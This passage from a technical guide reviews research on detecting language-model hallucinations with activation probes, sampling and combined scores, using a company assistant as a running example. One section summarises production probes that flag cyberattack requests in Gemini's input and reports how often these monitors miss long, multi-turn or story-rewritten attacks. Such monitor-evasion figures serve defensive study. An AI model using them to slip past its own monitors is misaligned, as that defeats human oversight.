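so an answer with a 5% risk would get a score of 50%. This does not change the ranking, and the company can convert the scores back with *p* = *q*/(*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)) before calibrating them on ordinary traffic.

Larger probes can use patterns that linear probes miss. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that small neural networks detect hallucinated tokens better than linear probes do. Salehmohamed and colleagues compared five networks on 5,000 separate answers. The simplest averaged the activations over all layers and tokens and had an AUROC of 0.74. The best modelled the tokens within each layer, then the relations between layers, and had an AUROC of 0.86. These results come from one older model, so a builder should train a linear probe first and replace it only if a larger one does better on the company's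 own answers.

### Early probes: SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, a classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether a statement is likely to be false. Many later detectors are also classifiers trained on activations from a single pass through the model.

Kossen and colleagues (2024) changed the training target with semantic entropy probes, which learn to predict the semantic entropy of a question's answers from activations alone. The builder samples several answers to each training question and computes their entropy, but does not need to know which answers are right. Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples, though it is somewhat less accurate than computing semantic entropy from samples. Like the sampling method, it gives a low risk to errors the model makes consistently, because it was trained on their low entropy.

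Yang and colleagues tested both methods on three models and four datasets. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the AUROC was 0.77 for SAPLMA and 0.69 for semantic entropy probes. Their own method, TriLens, averaged 0.91. At three points in each layer, TriLens applies the model's output matrix to the intermediate result, which shows what tokens the model would favour at that point, and records the entropy of the token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, this produces 84 numbers across all layers, whereas the activations contain thousands per layer. They ran the same prepared examples through every model, so some wrong answers may not have been ones the model would have given. TriLens may therefore perform worse on a model's own mistakes.

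### Flag invented names and dates in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of correct facts and one invented date, and a reviewer can't locate the error from a single score for the whole answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity occupies a definite run of tokens, while a claim may not become clear until the sentence is finished.

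The researchers wrote more than 20,000 prompts about specialist topics, famous people, academic references and court cases. In them, they asked for as many specific details as possible, which also produces many errors. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers treated entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

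These labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In another test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Labelling errors at this rate would be a serious problem for the company assistant. If 5% of the entities in its answers were wrong, the process would correctly flag about 4% of all entities and wrongly flag another 15%, so only about one in five flagged entities would be wrong. The company would need a more accurate labelling process, human review of the flagged entities, or training questions that produce more errors.

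The probe uses the linear formula above, applied to each token's activation at about 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Its loss has an extra term because often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake may lie only in the final digits. With BCE for the logistic loss, *T* for the tokens, *S* for the labelled entities and *a_i* for a weight of 10 on tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, the loss is

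$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} a_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s \in S} \text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

The first sum trains the probe on every token. The second counts only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so a wrong entity needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a correct entity has to score low. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the weight shifts from the first sum to the second.

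On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices inserted into the model's layers, raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. But adapters also change the model's activations, which can change what it writes. The researchers limited this by penalizing changes in the model's behaviour during training.

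Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers did not work as well on long ones. Although the labels covered only entities, the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. The researchers demonstrated a system that stops and declines to answer when the risk is high. For the company assistant, a high score on "60" could instead make the software pause the answer and look up the expenses policy.

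Han, Band and colleagues (2025) score whole claims instead of tokens. In a seminar presentation of their work, *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Shin (2026) explains that a second language model splits the finished answer into claims. The probe then receives a hidden state for each claim, taken either from the model that wrote the answer or from a smaller one. An automatic fact-checker that searches Wikipedia or the web supplies the training labels but is not used after training.

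Han and colleagues report that their method, using only one answer from the model, performs comparably to methods that need many samples. It can assess a claim that contains no invented name, such as "Payroll pays approved claims with the next salary". However, it needs another model call to split the answer into claims, and it cannot score a claim until the model has written it, so Obeso and colleagues' token scores suit streaming better.

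### Score the question before the model answers

Bhatnagar and colleagues designed DRIFT to work even earlier. After the model has processed the question, a small network uses the question's activations to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. If the risk of a wrong answer is high, the system can send the question to a stronger model or search for documents; otherwise the model continues as usual. The network uses less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token, and sending a question elsewhere adds less delay than generating a token.

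The researchers tested this on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.87 over the four datasets when the detector used only the question, and from 0.87 to 0.94 when it also used the answer. Across all three models, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.87 with the question alone and 0.76 to 0.94 with the answer added. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the result from the best layer for each combination of model and dataset.

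The detector can also run partway through an answer. On multiple-choice questions that required several steps of reasoning, AUROC was 4.9 points higher with the complete answer than with its first 5%. A layer could therefore make an early decision from the question and revise it as the answer develops.

To test transfer, the researchers fixed the layer, trained on one dataset and tested on another. Most results with the question alone were between 0.72 and 0.88. All the datasets consisted of factual questions, so these results do not show that the detector would work on summaries or tool calls. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that every detector they analysed performed close to random on unfamiliar data, and that a spurious cue explained much of the leading method's earlier success.

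The evidence for routing comes from a simpler experiment in which the system discards the least certain questions. On trivia questions, Bhatnagar and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 85.7% on all questions to 91.6% after discarding 20% of them and 97.7% after discarding 60%. But the paper's dataset statistics list the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark as 56.7%. The researchers also did not send the discarded questions to a stronger model. The experiment supports ranking questions by certainty, but a builder cannot use it to predict how many errors routing would remove.

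The DRIFT paper says the method cannot detect systematic errors from incorrect training data or logical errors in reasoning. The old expenses deadline is one such systematic error. Other probes may do better on these errors, since Tan and colleagues' probe still worked fairly well on consistent errors. Even so, a low probe score on the question should not exempt a payroll answer from a document check.

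### Pool a long text without losing a short signal

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on pooling. Its probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They do not detect factual errors, and the researchers did not test them on the model's output. The results are still relevant because an invented date, like a harmful request hidden in a large code base, may occupy only a few tokens of a long text.

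Most of the probes first pass each token's activation through a small neural network. A learned vector turns the result into a score *s_j* for token *j*. In probes that use attention, another learned vector gives the token a positive weight *a_j*. The table shows how four pooling methods combine these numbers. It assumes that eight neighbouring tokens contain the signal. Each of them scores 5 and has an attention weight of 20, while every other token scores −1 and has a weight of 1. The probe flags the text if the result is positive.

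| Pooling | Formula | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | 1.40 | −0.95 |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_j s_j \,/ \sum_j a_j$ | 4.58 | −0.17 |
| MultiMax | $\max_j s_j$ | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Rolling window | Highest attention average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 4.93 | 4.93 |

The mean includes every irrelevant token, so a long text dilutes the signal. Attention weights delay this problem but do not remove it, because 992 tokens with a small weight can still outweigh eight with a large one. MultiMax uses only the highest score, so the length of the text makes no difference. The rolling window averages over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. The attention-based and MultiMax probes run several such calculations, called heads, and add the results.

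Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and very long ones. They built the long prompts by combining a request with software code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data. The table shows the results on long prompts, and each probe's figures come from the best of 100 training runs, selected on validation data.

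| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe, rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but almost every attack in long ones. A team that tested it only on short prompts would not have discovered the problem.

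MultiMax caught nearly all the attacks but raised more false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Because MultiMax takes a maximum over tokens, every token has a chance to trigger a flag. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a prompt of a million tokens would almost always cause one. A rolling window reduces the effect of one unusual token by averaging it with its neighbours.

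Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe gave similar results without the extra cost. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, so better pooling did not handle every change in the input. Sending uncertain cases to a language model reduced the overall error further.

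The researchers came closest to testing for factual error in a separate experiment on Gemma-2-9B with TruthfulQA, a dataset about truthfulness. An attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and logistic regression had 0.93. The training and test data came from the same source, so the experiment did not include the jump in length on which the simpler probes had failed. A company whose answers are always short may therefore gain little from elaborate pooling. For long answers, the Gemini results are a good reason to test a rolling-window probe, but the company would have to train the probe on factual errors.

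### Run the probe inside the serving engine

A linear probe adds very little computation. With 4,096-dimensional activations, it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion. Salehmohamed and colleagues' larger probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds per answer, while generating the answer took 4.33 seconds.

Moving activations to another program is a bigger problem. At 4,096 dimensions and 2 bytes per number, one layer's activations for 1,000 tokens take up

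$$4{,}096 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 = 8{,}192{,}000 \text{ bytes} \approx 8.2 \text{ MB}$$

At 300 tokens per answer, one layer of the company assistant produces about 246 GB of activations a day. Salehmohamed and colleagues kept all 32 layers for 96 tokens, which took about 25 MB per answer. A probe should therefore run inside the serving engine, directly after its layer, and keep only the scores. At 2 bytes per score, the company would store 60 MB a day.

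Most pooling methods can update their result as each token arrives. A mean needs a running sum and a count, MultiMax needs the highest score so far, and a rolling window needs the last ten scores and weights. Attention pooling needs two running totals for each head, as Kramár and colleagues point out, so the engine does not have to store or revisit earlier activations. After token *t*, the pooled score is

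$$A_t = \frac{N_{t-1} + a_t s_t}{D_{t-1} + a_t}$$

where *N* is the running total of the weighted scores and *D* is the running total of the weights.

LoRA adapters complicate this arrangement because the engine must either generate the answer with the adapted model, which may change the text, or process the answer a second time with the adapters on. The gain from 0.87 to 0.90 in Obeso and colleagues' test may not justify a second pass for all traffic.

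Storing activations makes more sense during development. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk when a probe uses a single layer, because developers can then try many designs without rerunning the language model. The saved activations should come from the production engine, with the same prompt format and numerical precision. Otherwise, the probe may learn from activations that don't occur in use.

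### Two routes without access to the weights

A customer of a closed API cannot train a probe on the model that answers its questions. The customer can instead rely on a score from the provider or run the finished text through an open model.

#### A score computed by the provider

A provider could run a probe and return its score with each answer, without releasing the weights or activations. The LatentAudit score estimates whether an answer is faithful to the documents the model was given, and a provider could also return a cryptographic proof with it.

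The method turns the answer's activations into one vector, **a**, and the documents into another, **d**. A separate embedding model produces the document vector, and a matrix fitted on 200 examples converts it to the same number of dimensions as the activations. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between them:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{d})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{d})}$$

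The matrix Σ, also estimated from the examples, describes how much values normally vary in each direction. A gap of 2 counts as 0.5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 4, and a gap of 1 counts as 4 where the standard deviation is 0.25. If these are the only two gaps, the distance is √(0.5² + 4²), or about 4.03. The system flags the answer if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The score had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-3-8B's answers to questions about medical research, and took 0.77 milliseconds to compute. Half the examples were hallucinations that Yu and colleagues created by replacing the documents with contradictory ones, and such hallucinations may be easier to detect than natural mistakes. AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 on questions that combine facts from two documents when one of the documents was missing. Like other document checks, the method treats the documents as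 true.

The zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that the provider calculated the distance correctly and compared it with the stated threshold. The verifier does not see the private inputs, which are the two vectors and the inverse of Σ. Creating the proof takes a further 11 to 12 milliseconds.

However, the proof does not involve rerunning the language model. The provider supplies the activations, so the proof cannot establish that they came from the answer the customer received. As with Koomullil's certificates, the accuracy of the score needs separate testing. Publishing each proof on a blockchain may also be expensive. The paper's main text puts the total cost at $0.0017 per query, but an appendix gives $1.09 for the blockchain check alone. For the company assistant, those figures come to $170 and $109,000 a day.

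If the company uses a provider's score, it cannot control what the probe learns. It cannot add its own examples of mistakes to the training data or choose another layer if the probe ranks payroll errors badly. It can collect labelled answers to test and recalibrate the score, but it may have to repeat this work if the provider changes the probe or the model.

#### An open model that reads the finished text

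The company can instead host an open model, pass it the question and the closed model's answer, and run a probe on the open model's activations. This takes one pass over the text, and the company controls the labels, the layer and the threshold.

Obeso and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this route. Their probes also detected hallucinations in text written by models other than the one they were trained on. Han and colleagues' design also lets a smaller model supply the hidden states. *FacLens* (2025) found similar patterns in how different models represent questions they will answer incorrectly, so a probe built for one model could transfer to another. Yu and colleagues suggest using a smaller open model to check a closed one but do not test the idea.

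The main loss is information about the closed model's own uncertainty. Suppose its hidden reasoning wavers between 30 and 60 days before it writes "60 days". The open model receives only the finished sentence, and its activations reflect its own information about the subject. If it has never encountered the company's expenses policy, it has little basis for rating one number as more likely than the other. The probe may also flag a correct but obscure fact that the larger closed model has learned and the open model has not.

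An open model also takes extra computation and cannot score an answer before the closed model has written it. With streaming, the score may arrive too late to withhold a sentence. The company should train and test the probe on labelled answers from the closed model. Results on the open model's own answers would reflect the writing model's uncertainty, which the probe cannot read when the closed model writes the answer.

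## Measure what each signal adds to the others

A signal's AUROC does not measure how much the signal would improve a layer that already has others. Suppose the company assistant's layer catches 3,000 of the 5,000 daily errors by comparing repeated samples, and a new probe also catches 3,000 when tested alone. If both catch the same 3,000, the probe adds nothing. If they miss errors independently, together they miss 16% (40% of 40%) and catch 4,200. The probe also raises false alarms of its own, so the builder has to compare the layer with and without it at the same number of flags, or over the whole ROC curve.

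### Two views of what activations contain

Researchers disagree about how much activations add to what the output reveals. Orgad and colleagues (2025) state one view in their title, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, similarly argue that token probabilities capture only part of the information in a model's hidden states. They tested nine detectors on five models that answer questions about images from inside the digestive tract. On every model, ReXTrust, the only detector that read activations, beat the best of the other eight, by 0.095 to 0.335 AUROC.

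Li, Ma and Wang (2026) argue in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that the output can already provide much of what a probe detects, so a probe with a high AUROC may add little. They also report that Orgad and colleagues found probes had only a limited advantage over output logits (raw token scores) when tested across datasets.

Both views can be right. A model computes its token probabilities from its activations, so the activations contain whatever those probabilities reveal. But a probe has to learn to find this information among thousands of numbers, often from only a few thousand labelled answers, whereas logprobs provide it directly. A builder needs to know how much a probe adds to a verification layer that already makes good use of the output.

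The endoscopy benchmark does not settle this. ReXTrust trained on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model, while its rivals were fixed formulas or used ready-made language models. Each image came with 12 set questions. The researchers kept all the questions about one image together when they split the data, but similar questions could still appear in both training and test sets. ReXTrust may therefore have learned which questions a model usually gets wrong. The benchmark did not include a classifier trained on only the questions and answers, which would have tested this explanation.

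### OpenHalDet: 16 detectors on the same answers

OpenHalDet, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, makes the comparison fairer by running 16 detectors on the same answers. It covers 17 datasets and four main models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers excluded the abstentions. The methods that compare samples all used the same five extra answers per question.

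On Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.665 for gray-box detectors, 0.661 for black-box detectors and 0.659 for white-box detectors. These averages are a poor measure of the value of access because each depends on which detectors the researchers included. The white-box group contains MIND, which averaged 0.75 on this model, and CCS, which averaged 0.57. A builder would use only the better one, so the best result in each group is more informative. The table shows these best results for Llama-3.1-8B.

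| Task | Best black-box | Best gray-box | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Tool calls | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual reading questions | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

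The difference is clearest on tool calls, where SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 and perplexity, a score based on the answer's average log-probability, had 0.83. The best white-box detector also led on tool calls for the other three models, by 0.08 to 0.18. On code, activations barely helped, and on multilingual questions a black-box method came first. The ranking can also change with the model. On mathematics with Qwen3-14B, a gray-box entropy score reached 0.83, slightly above the best white-box detector, and SAPLMA only 0.77.

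The comparison still favours some of the probes. The researchers used 60% of each dataset's answers for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so a supervised probe such as SAPLMA could learn from labelled answers to the same kind of question as those in the test. The gray-box methods and black-box signals such as stated confidence needed no training. A company would get this advantage from SAPLMA only if it had labelled answers from its own traffic.

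Labels may not explain the whole difference. OpenHalDet describes MIND as unsupervised, and MIND scored 0.92 on the same tool calls. But MIND still trains a detector on data, unlike perplexity. Training can also make a large difference to output signals, as HALT showed with logprobs. To isolate what activations add, researchers have to train a detector on the output with the same labels and then add the activations.

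### The conditional gain of activations

Li, Ma and Wang ran that experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier from a public catalogue. They counted a response as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions, each with a reference answer.

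Their output baseline combines five blocks of information:

| Block | Identifier recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The identifiers in the response | The chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, entropy, agreement among samples, stated confidence | Scores of the four letters, entropy, agreement among samples |
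| Prompt | The prompt and the type of task | The question and all options |

The researchers trained a logistic regression on each block to predict errors. A second logistic regression then combined the five scores into the baseline, *S*\*. To add the hidden states, *H*, they trained another logistic regression on activations from a layer 70% of the way through the model and gave its score to the combining step as a sixth input. The conditional gain is the resulting change in AUROC:

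$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^{*}+H) - \text{AUROC}(S^{*})$$

Both sides used the same answers, data splits and output scores, so they differed only in the extra column. The combining step learned from scores on answers the block classifiers had not trained on. Otherwise it would have given the most weight to whichever block had memorized its training data best.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) | Share of misranked pairs removed |
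|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 (0.026 to 0.052) | 17% |

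The hidden states improved detection in every case. The probe alone did better on recall than on multiple choice, but it improved detection less on recall. A builder who saw only the probe's own AUROC would have expected the larger gain there.

The last two rows show how much the gain depends on the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, with a median response of 886 characters, but the original text block contained only the option it chose. Adding the full response improved the baseline and reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen's median response was a single letter, so the same change reduced its gain only from 0.029 to 0.028.

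#### The ceiling effect

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a strong baseline leaves little room for improvement. Qwen's recall baseline of 0.989 could gain at most 0.011, however good the probe was. Having the probe read a separate statement about each identifier raised its own AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding it to the baseline rose only from 0.002 to 0.004.

The last column of the results table, calculated from the reported AUROCs, accounts for this ceiling by dividing each gain by the baseline's 1 − AUROC, the share of pairs the baseline ranks wrongly. For Qwen's recall task, the gain of 0.0016 is 14% of the baseline's 0.0111. The hidden states removed a similar share of ranking mistakes on both tasks, between 14% and 17% once Llama's baseline included the full response. The small absolute gains on recall therefore do not show that activations add less new information there.

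The recall baseline may also be unrealistically strong. The same invented identifier could appear in both the training and test data, and a classifier that saw only the identifiers reached 0.983 for Qwen. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data how well the detectors would work on unseen identifiers. A real layer would not need a classifier for this task, since a catalogue lookup would find every such error. The multiple-choice results are a better guide to errors that a lookup cannot catch.

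#### What sampling and probabilities add to a probe

A large conditional gain can mean that the baseline is poor. In the same experiment, Li, Ma and Wang removed the generation and sampling block on Qwen's multiple-choice questions. The baseline fell to 0.568 and the conditional gain of the hidden states rose to 0.257, but the complete detector fell from 0.849 to 0.825.

With all the output blocks and the probe, the AUROC was 0.849. It fell to 0.820 without the probe and to 0.825 without token probabilities and samples, so the probe added 0.029 and the other two together added 0.024. Most of what either source detected was also available from the other, but not all of it. On questions like these, a probe would be a modest improvement for a company that hosts its own model and already pays for sampling, and a large one for a company with neither token probabilities nor samples.

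Combining signals can also lose information. On multiple choice, Qwen's generation and sampling block alone scored 0.826, slightly above the five-block baseline's 0.820. The full detector's gain was 0.023 over that block, compared with 0.029 over the baseline. Before looking at the labels, the researchers had decided to accept a baseline only if it was at most 0.02 worse than each block, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

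The gain also depends on the probe. On multiple choice, logistic regression added 0.029, while a small neural network added only 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. The study used one fixed layer and two fairly old models, so the gain might be larger with a better layer or smaller with a newer model. The results show that activations can add something to a strong baseline, but a company still has to measure how much.

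### Consistent errors

The average gain from adding activations to sampling can hide their benefit on the errors that sampling misses. These errors, which the model repeats consistently across samples, are the main reason to expect activations to be worth the extra work.

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on these errors, using four models and two datasets. For each pairing of model and dataset, they built two test sets with the same number of errors, one whose wrong answers were all consistent between samples and one whose wrong answers all varied. The table shows each detector's average over the eight pairings.

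| Detector | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), the model's verdict on its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy falls below 0.5 because it gives consistent errors the lowest possible score, while some correct answers vary between samples and look riskier. The other detectors all did worse on consistent errors too, although they were not certain to fail in this way.

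#### Do activations detect them, or only fail less?

The probes clearly detect something, since even on an unfamiliar dataset they ranked three quarters of the pairs correctly. But they were much less reliable here than on varying errors. The same-dataset probe ranked 19% of pairs the wrong way round, up from 9% on varying errors, and the other probe ranked 25% the wrong way round, up from 11%.

These results also come from favourable training conditions. Tan and colleagues trained the probes for this test on sets in which every wrong answer was a consistent error. An ordinary set of labelled answers contains both consistent and varying errors, and a probe trained on it could learn mainly from the varying ones. To reproduce the experiment, a company would have to sample several answers to each training question, find the consistent errors and make sure there were enough of them.

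The endoscopy study's headline figures are often harder to interpret on this point than they seem. Lawal and colleagues count an error as consistent if at least 80% of ten samples agree, while Tan and colleagues require all samples to agree. Under the 80% threshold, 8.9% of hallucinations were consistent overall, with a range of 0% to 20.4% across models. For example, Lingshu-32B wrongly named the colon in eight of ten answers about an image of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, and SelfCheckGPT gave that answer a risk of only 0.105.

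Lawal and colleagues present such errors as a reason to use activations, but they do not report ReXTrust's AUROC on those errors alone. Its overall AUROC on Lingshu-32B was 0.914. If 20.4% of the errors were consistent, and ReXTrust ranked all the others perfectly, an AUROC of just 0.58 on the consistent ones would be enough to produce that figure:

$$0.204 \times 0.58 + 0.796 \times 1 \approx 0.914$$

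The true value is probably higher, since no detector is likely to be perfect on the rest. But the overall score does not show that ReXTrust detects consistent errors well.

#### Test how stable the answer is inside the model

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for a different internal sign of consistent errors. They suggest that a fact learned in many contexts rests on many features of the model, while a repeated mistake may depend on a narrow pattern that a small disturbance can upset. Their method, EPGS, tests this in four steps:

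1. Generate an answer and find the main name in it, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. Compute the gradient for that name. This is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight in the model's last block would affect the name's probability.
3. Add random noise to the vectors that represent the question, and compute the gradient again.
4. Multiply the length of the first gradient by a measure of how much its direction changed.

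With *g* for the original gradient and *g′* for the one after adding noise, the score is

$$S = \lVert g \rVert \,\bigl(1-\cos(g,g')\bigr)$$

This example uses a gradient with two entries, although real gradients have millions. The gradient *g* = (3, 4) has length 5. If the noise changes it to (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the score is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If the noise changes it to (4, −3), the two directions are at right angles, so the cosine is 0 and the score is 5. By this method, the second answer would be much more likely to be wrong.

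The researchers tested EPGS on questions for which five samples largely agreed, keeping both correct and wrong answers. This is a fairer test of agreement-based methods than one that selects only the errors for consistency. Across two Llama models and three datasets, EPGS had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, while semantic entropy ranged from 0.58 to 0.71. Two other methods that use the geometry of hidden states ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, so access to activations alone did not solve the problem. In one setting, a version of semantic entropy that only counts answers nearly matched EPGS, at 0.761 against 0.766.

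Liew and colleagues did not compare EPGS with a supervised probe, so we can't tell from their test whether it would add anything to one. Unlike supervised probes, EPGS needs no labelled answers, but it adds delay because it requires a backward pass through the last block as well as a forward pass through the model. It works only when the answer contains a name it can isolate, and the researchers expect it to flag some correct but rare facts because the model may have memorized those too.

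Tan and colleagues suggest that some consistent errors may reflect common misconceptions in the training data. Such a claim would have appeared in many contexts, just as a fact would. Similarly, the company's old 60-day expenses deadline was true when the model learned it, so there is no obvious reason for the model's activations to mark it as false. Probes may work better on mistakes that the activations partly mark as false than on outdated information the model learned well. None of these studies separates these two kinds of error.

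#### A second model may help more

Tan and colleagues got a further improvement by passing the answer to a second model and training another probe on that model's activations. If *s_M* is the risk from the answering model's probe and *s_V* the risk from the second model's, the combined score is

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

The researchers used validation data to choose λ between 0 and 1. They tried four second models on science questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered, using only consistent errors. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.825.

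| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes | Weight on second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The two large models detected these errors better than the answering model's own activations did. The original probe added only 0.005 when combined with Llama-3.1-70B and received no weight when combined with Qwen2.5-72B.

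This is encouraging for customers of closed APIs, who can run the same check with an open model. Even the 3-billion-parameter models came close to the original probe. However, a company using a flagship closed model may not find an open model with more knowledge. The comparison also covers only one small answering model and one dataset.

The method works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same errors consistently. That overlap is low partly because one deviating sample excludes a question. Hossain and colleagues found a larger overlap among judges, so it isn't safe to assume that two models will usually be independent.

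### Combine the scores

Once a company knows which signals add information, it can combine them in a single score. For *K* confidence scores, the weighted average that Bouchard and Chauhan use is

$$\hat{s}(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\hat{s}_k(y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

One way to tune the weights on graded answers is to find those with the highest AUROC and then choose a threshold. Another is to choose the weights and threshold together to maximize a measure such as F1. The second method suits a company that already knows how it will use the score, because it improves performance at the chosen threshold rather than across all thresholds.

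The researchers tested the average on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. With answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, it ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six. The results were more modest by F1, which measures how well each method picks out correct answers. The average clearly beat the best individual score on one set of arithmetic problems, 0.62 to 0.58. It was within 0.01 of the best on four benchmarks and trailed it on the sixth, 0.49 to 0.53.

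A combined score that only ties the best individual score still has some value, because a builder would not know in advance which individual score to choose. But these tests combined only samples, token probabilities and judges, so they don't measure what activations would add.

The best way to combine scores also seems to depend on the data. Bouchard and Chauhan found that most individual scores outperformed a logistic regression combining them. Li, Ma and Wang used logistic regression successfully, but with more information about each answer and a separate step for combining the blocks. A builder can try both methods on the same graded answers.

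A weighted average can handle consistent errors poorly. Suppose the company weights agreement among samples at 0.5, token probability at 0.3 and support from a document at 0.2. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Agreement | Token probability | Document support | Weighted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60 days" (wrong, always repeated) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| "30 days" (correct, sometimes repeated) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

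The wrong answer gets the higher confidence even though the expenses policy contradicts it. Tuning the weights may not correct this. If consistent errors are rare in the graded answers, the weights will mostly reflect what works on other errors. A builder can let a clear contradiction or a failed exact check trigger an action on its own and use the weighted average for the remaining answers.

### Match the signals to the failures

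The next table summarizes the evidence for the four kinds of failure. Numbers are measured AUROCs. The first two columns show averages from Tan and colleagues. The other two show OpenHalDet results for the best detector of each kind, using Llama-3.1-8B and answers based on retrieved documents and tool calls. Results are comparable within a column, but different columns use different data. "Measured" also marks results that use a metric other than AUROC, and "inferred" marks cells based on how the check works.

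| Signal | Wrong answers that vary | Consistent errors | Unfaithful to a document | Faulty tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
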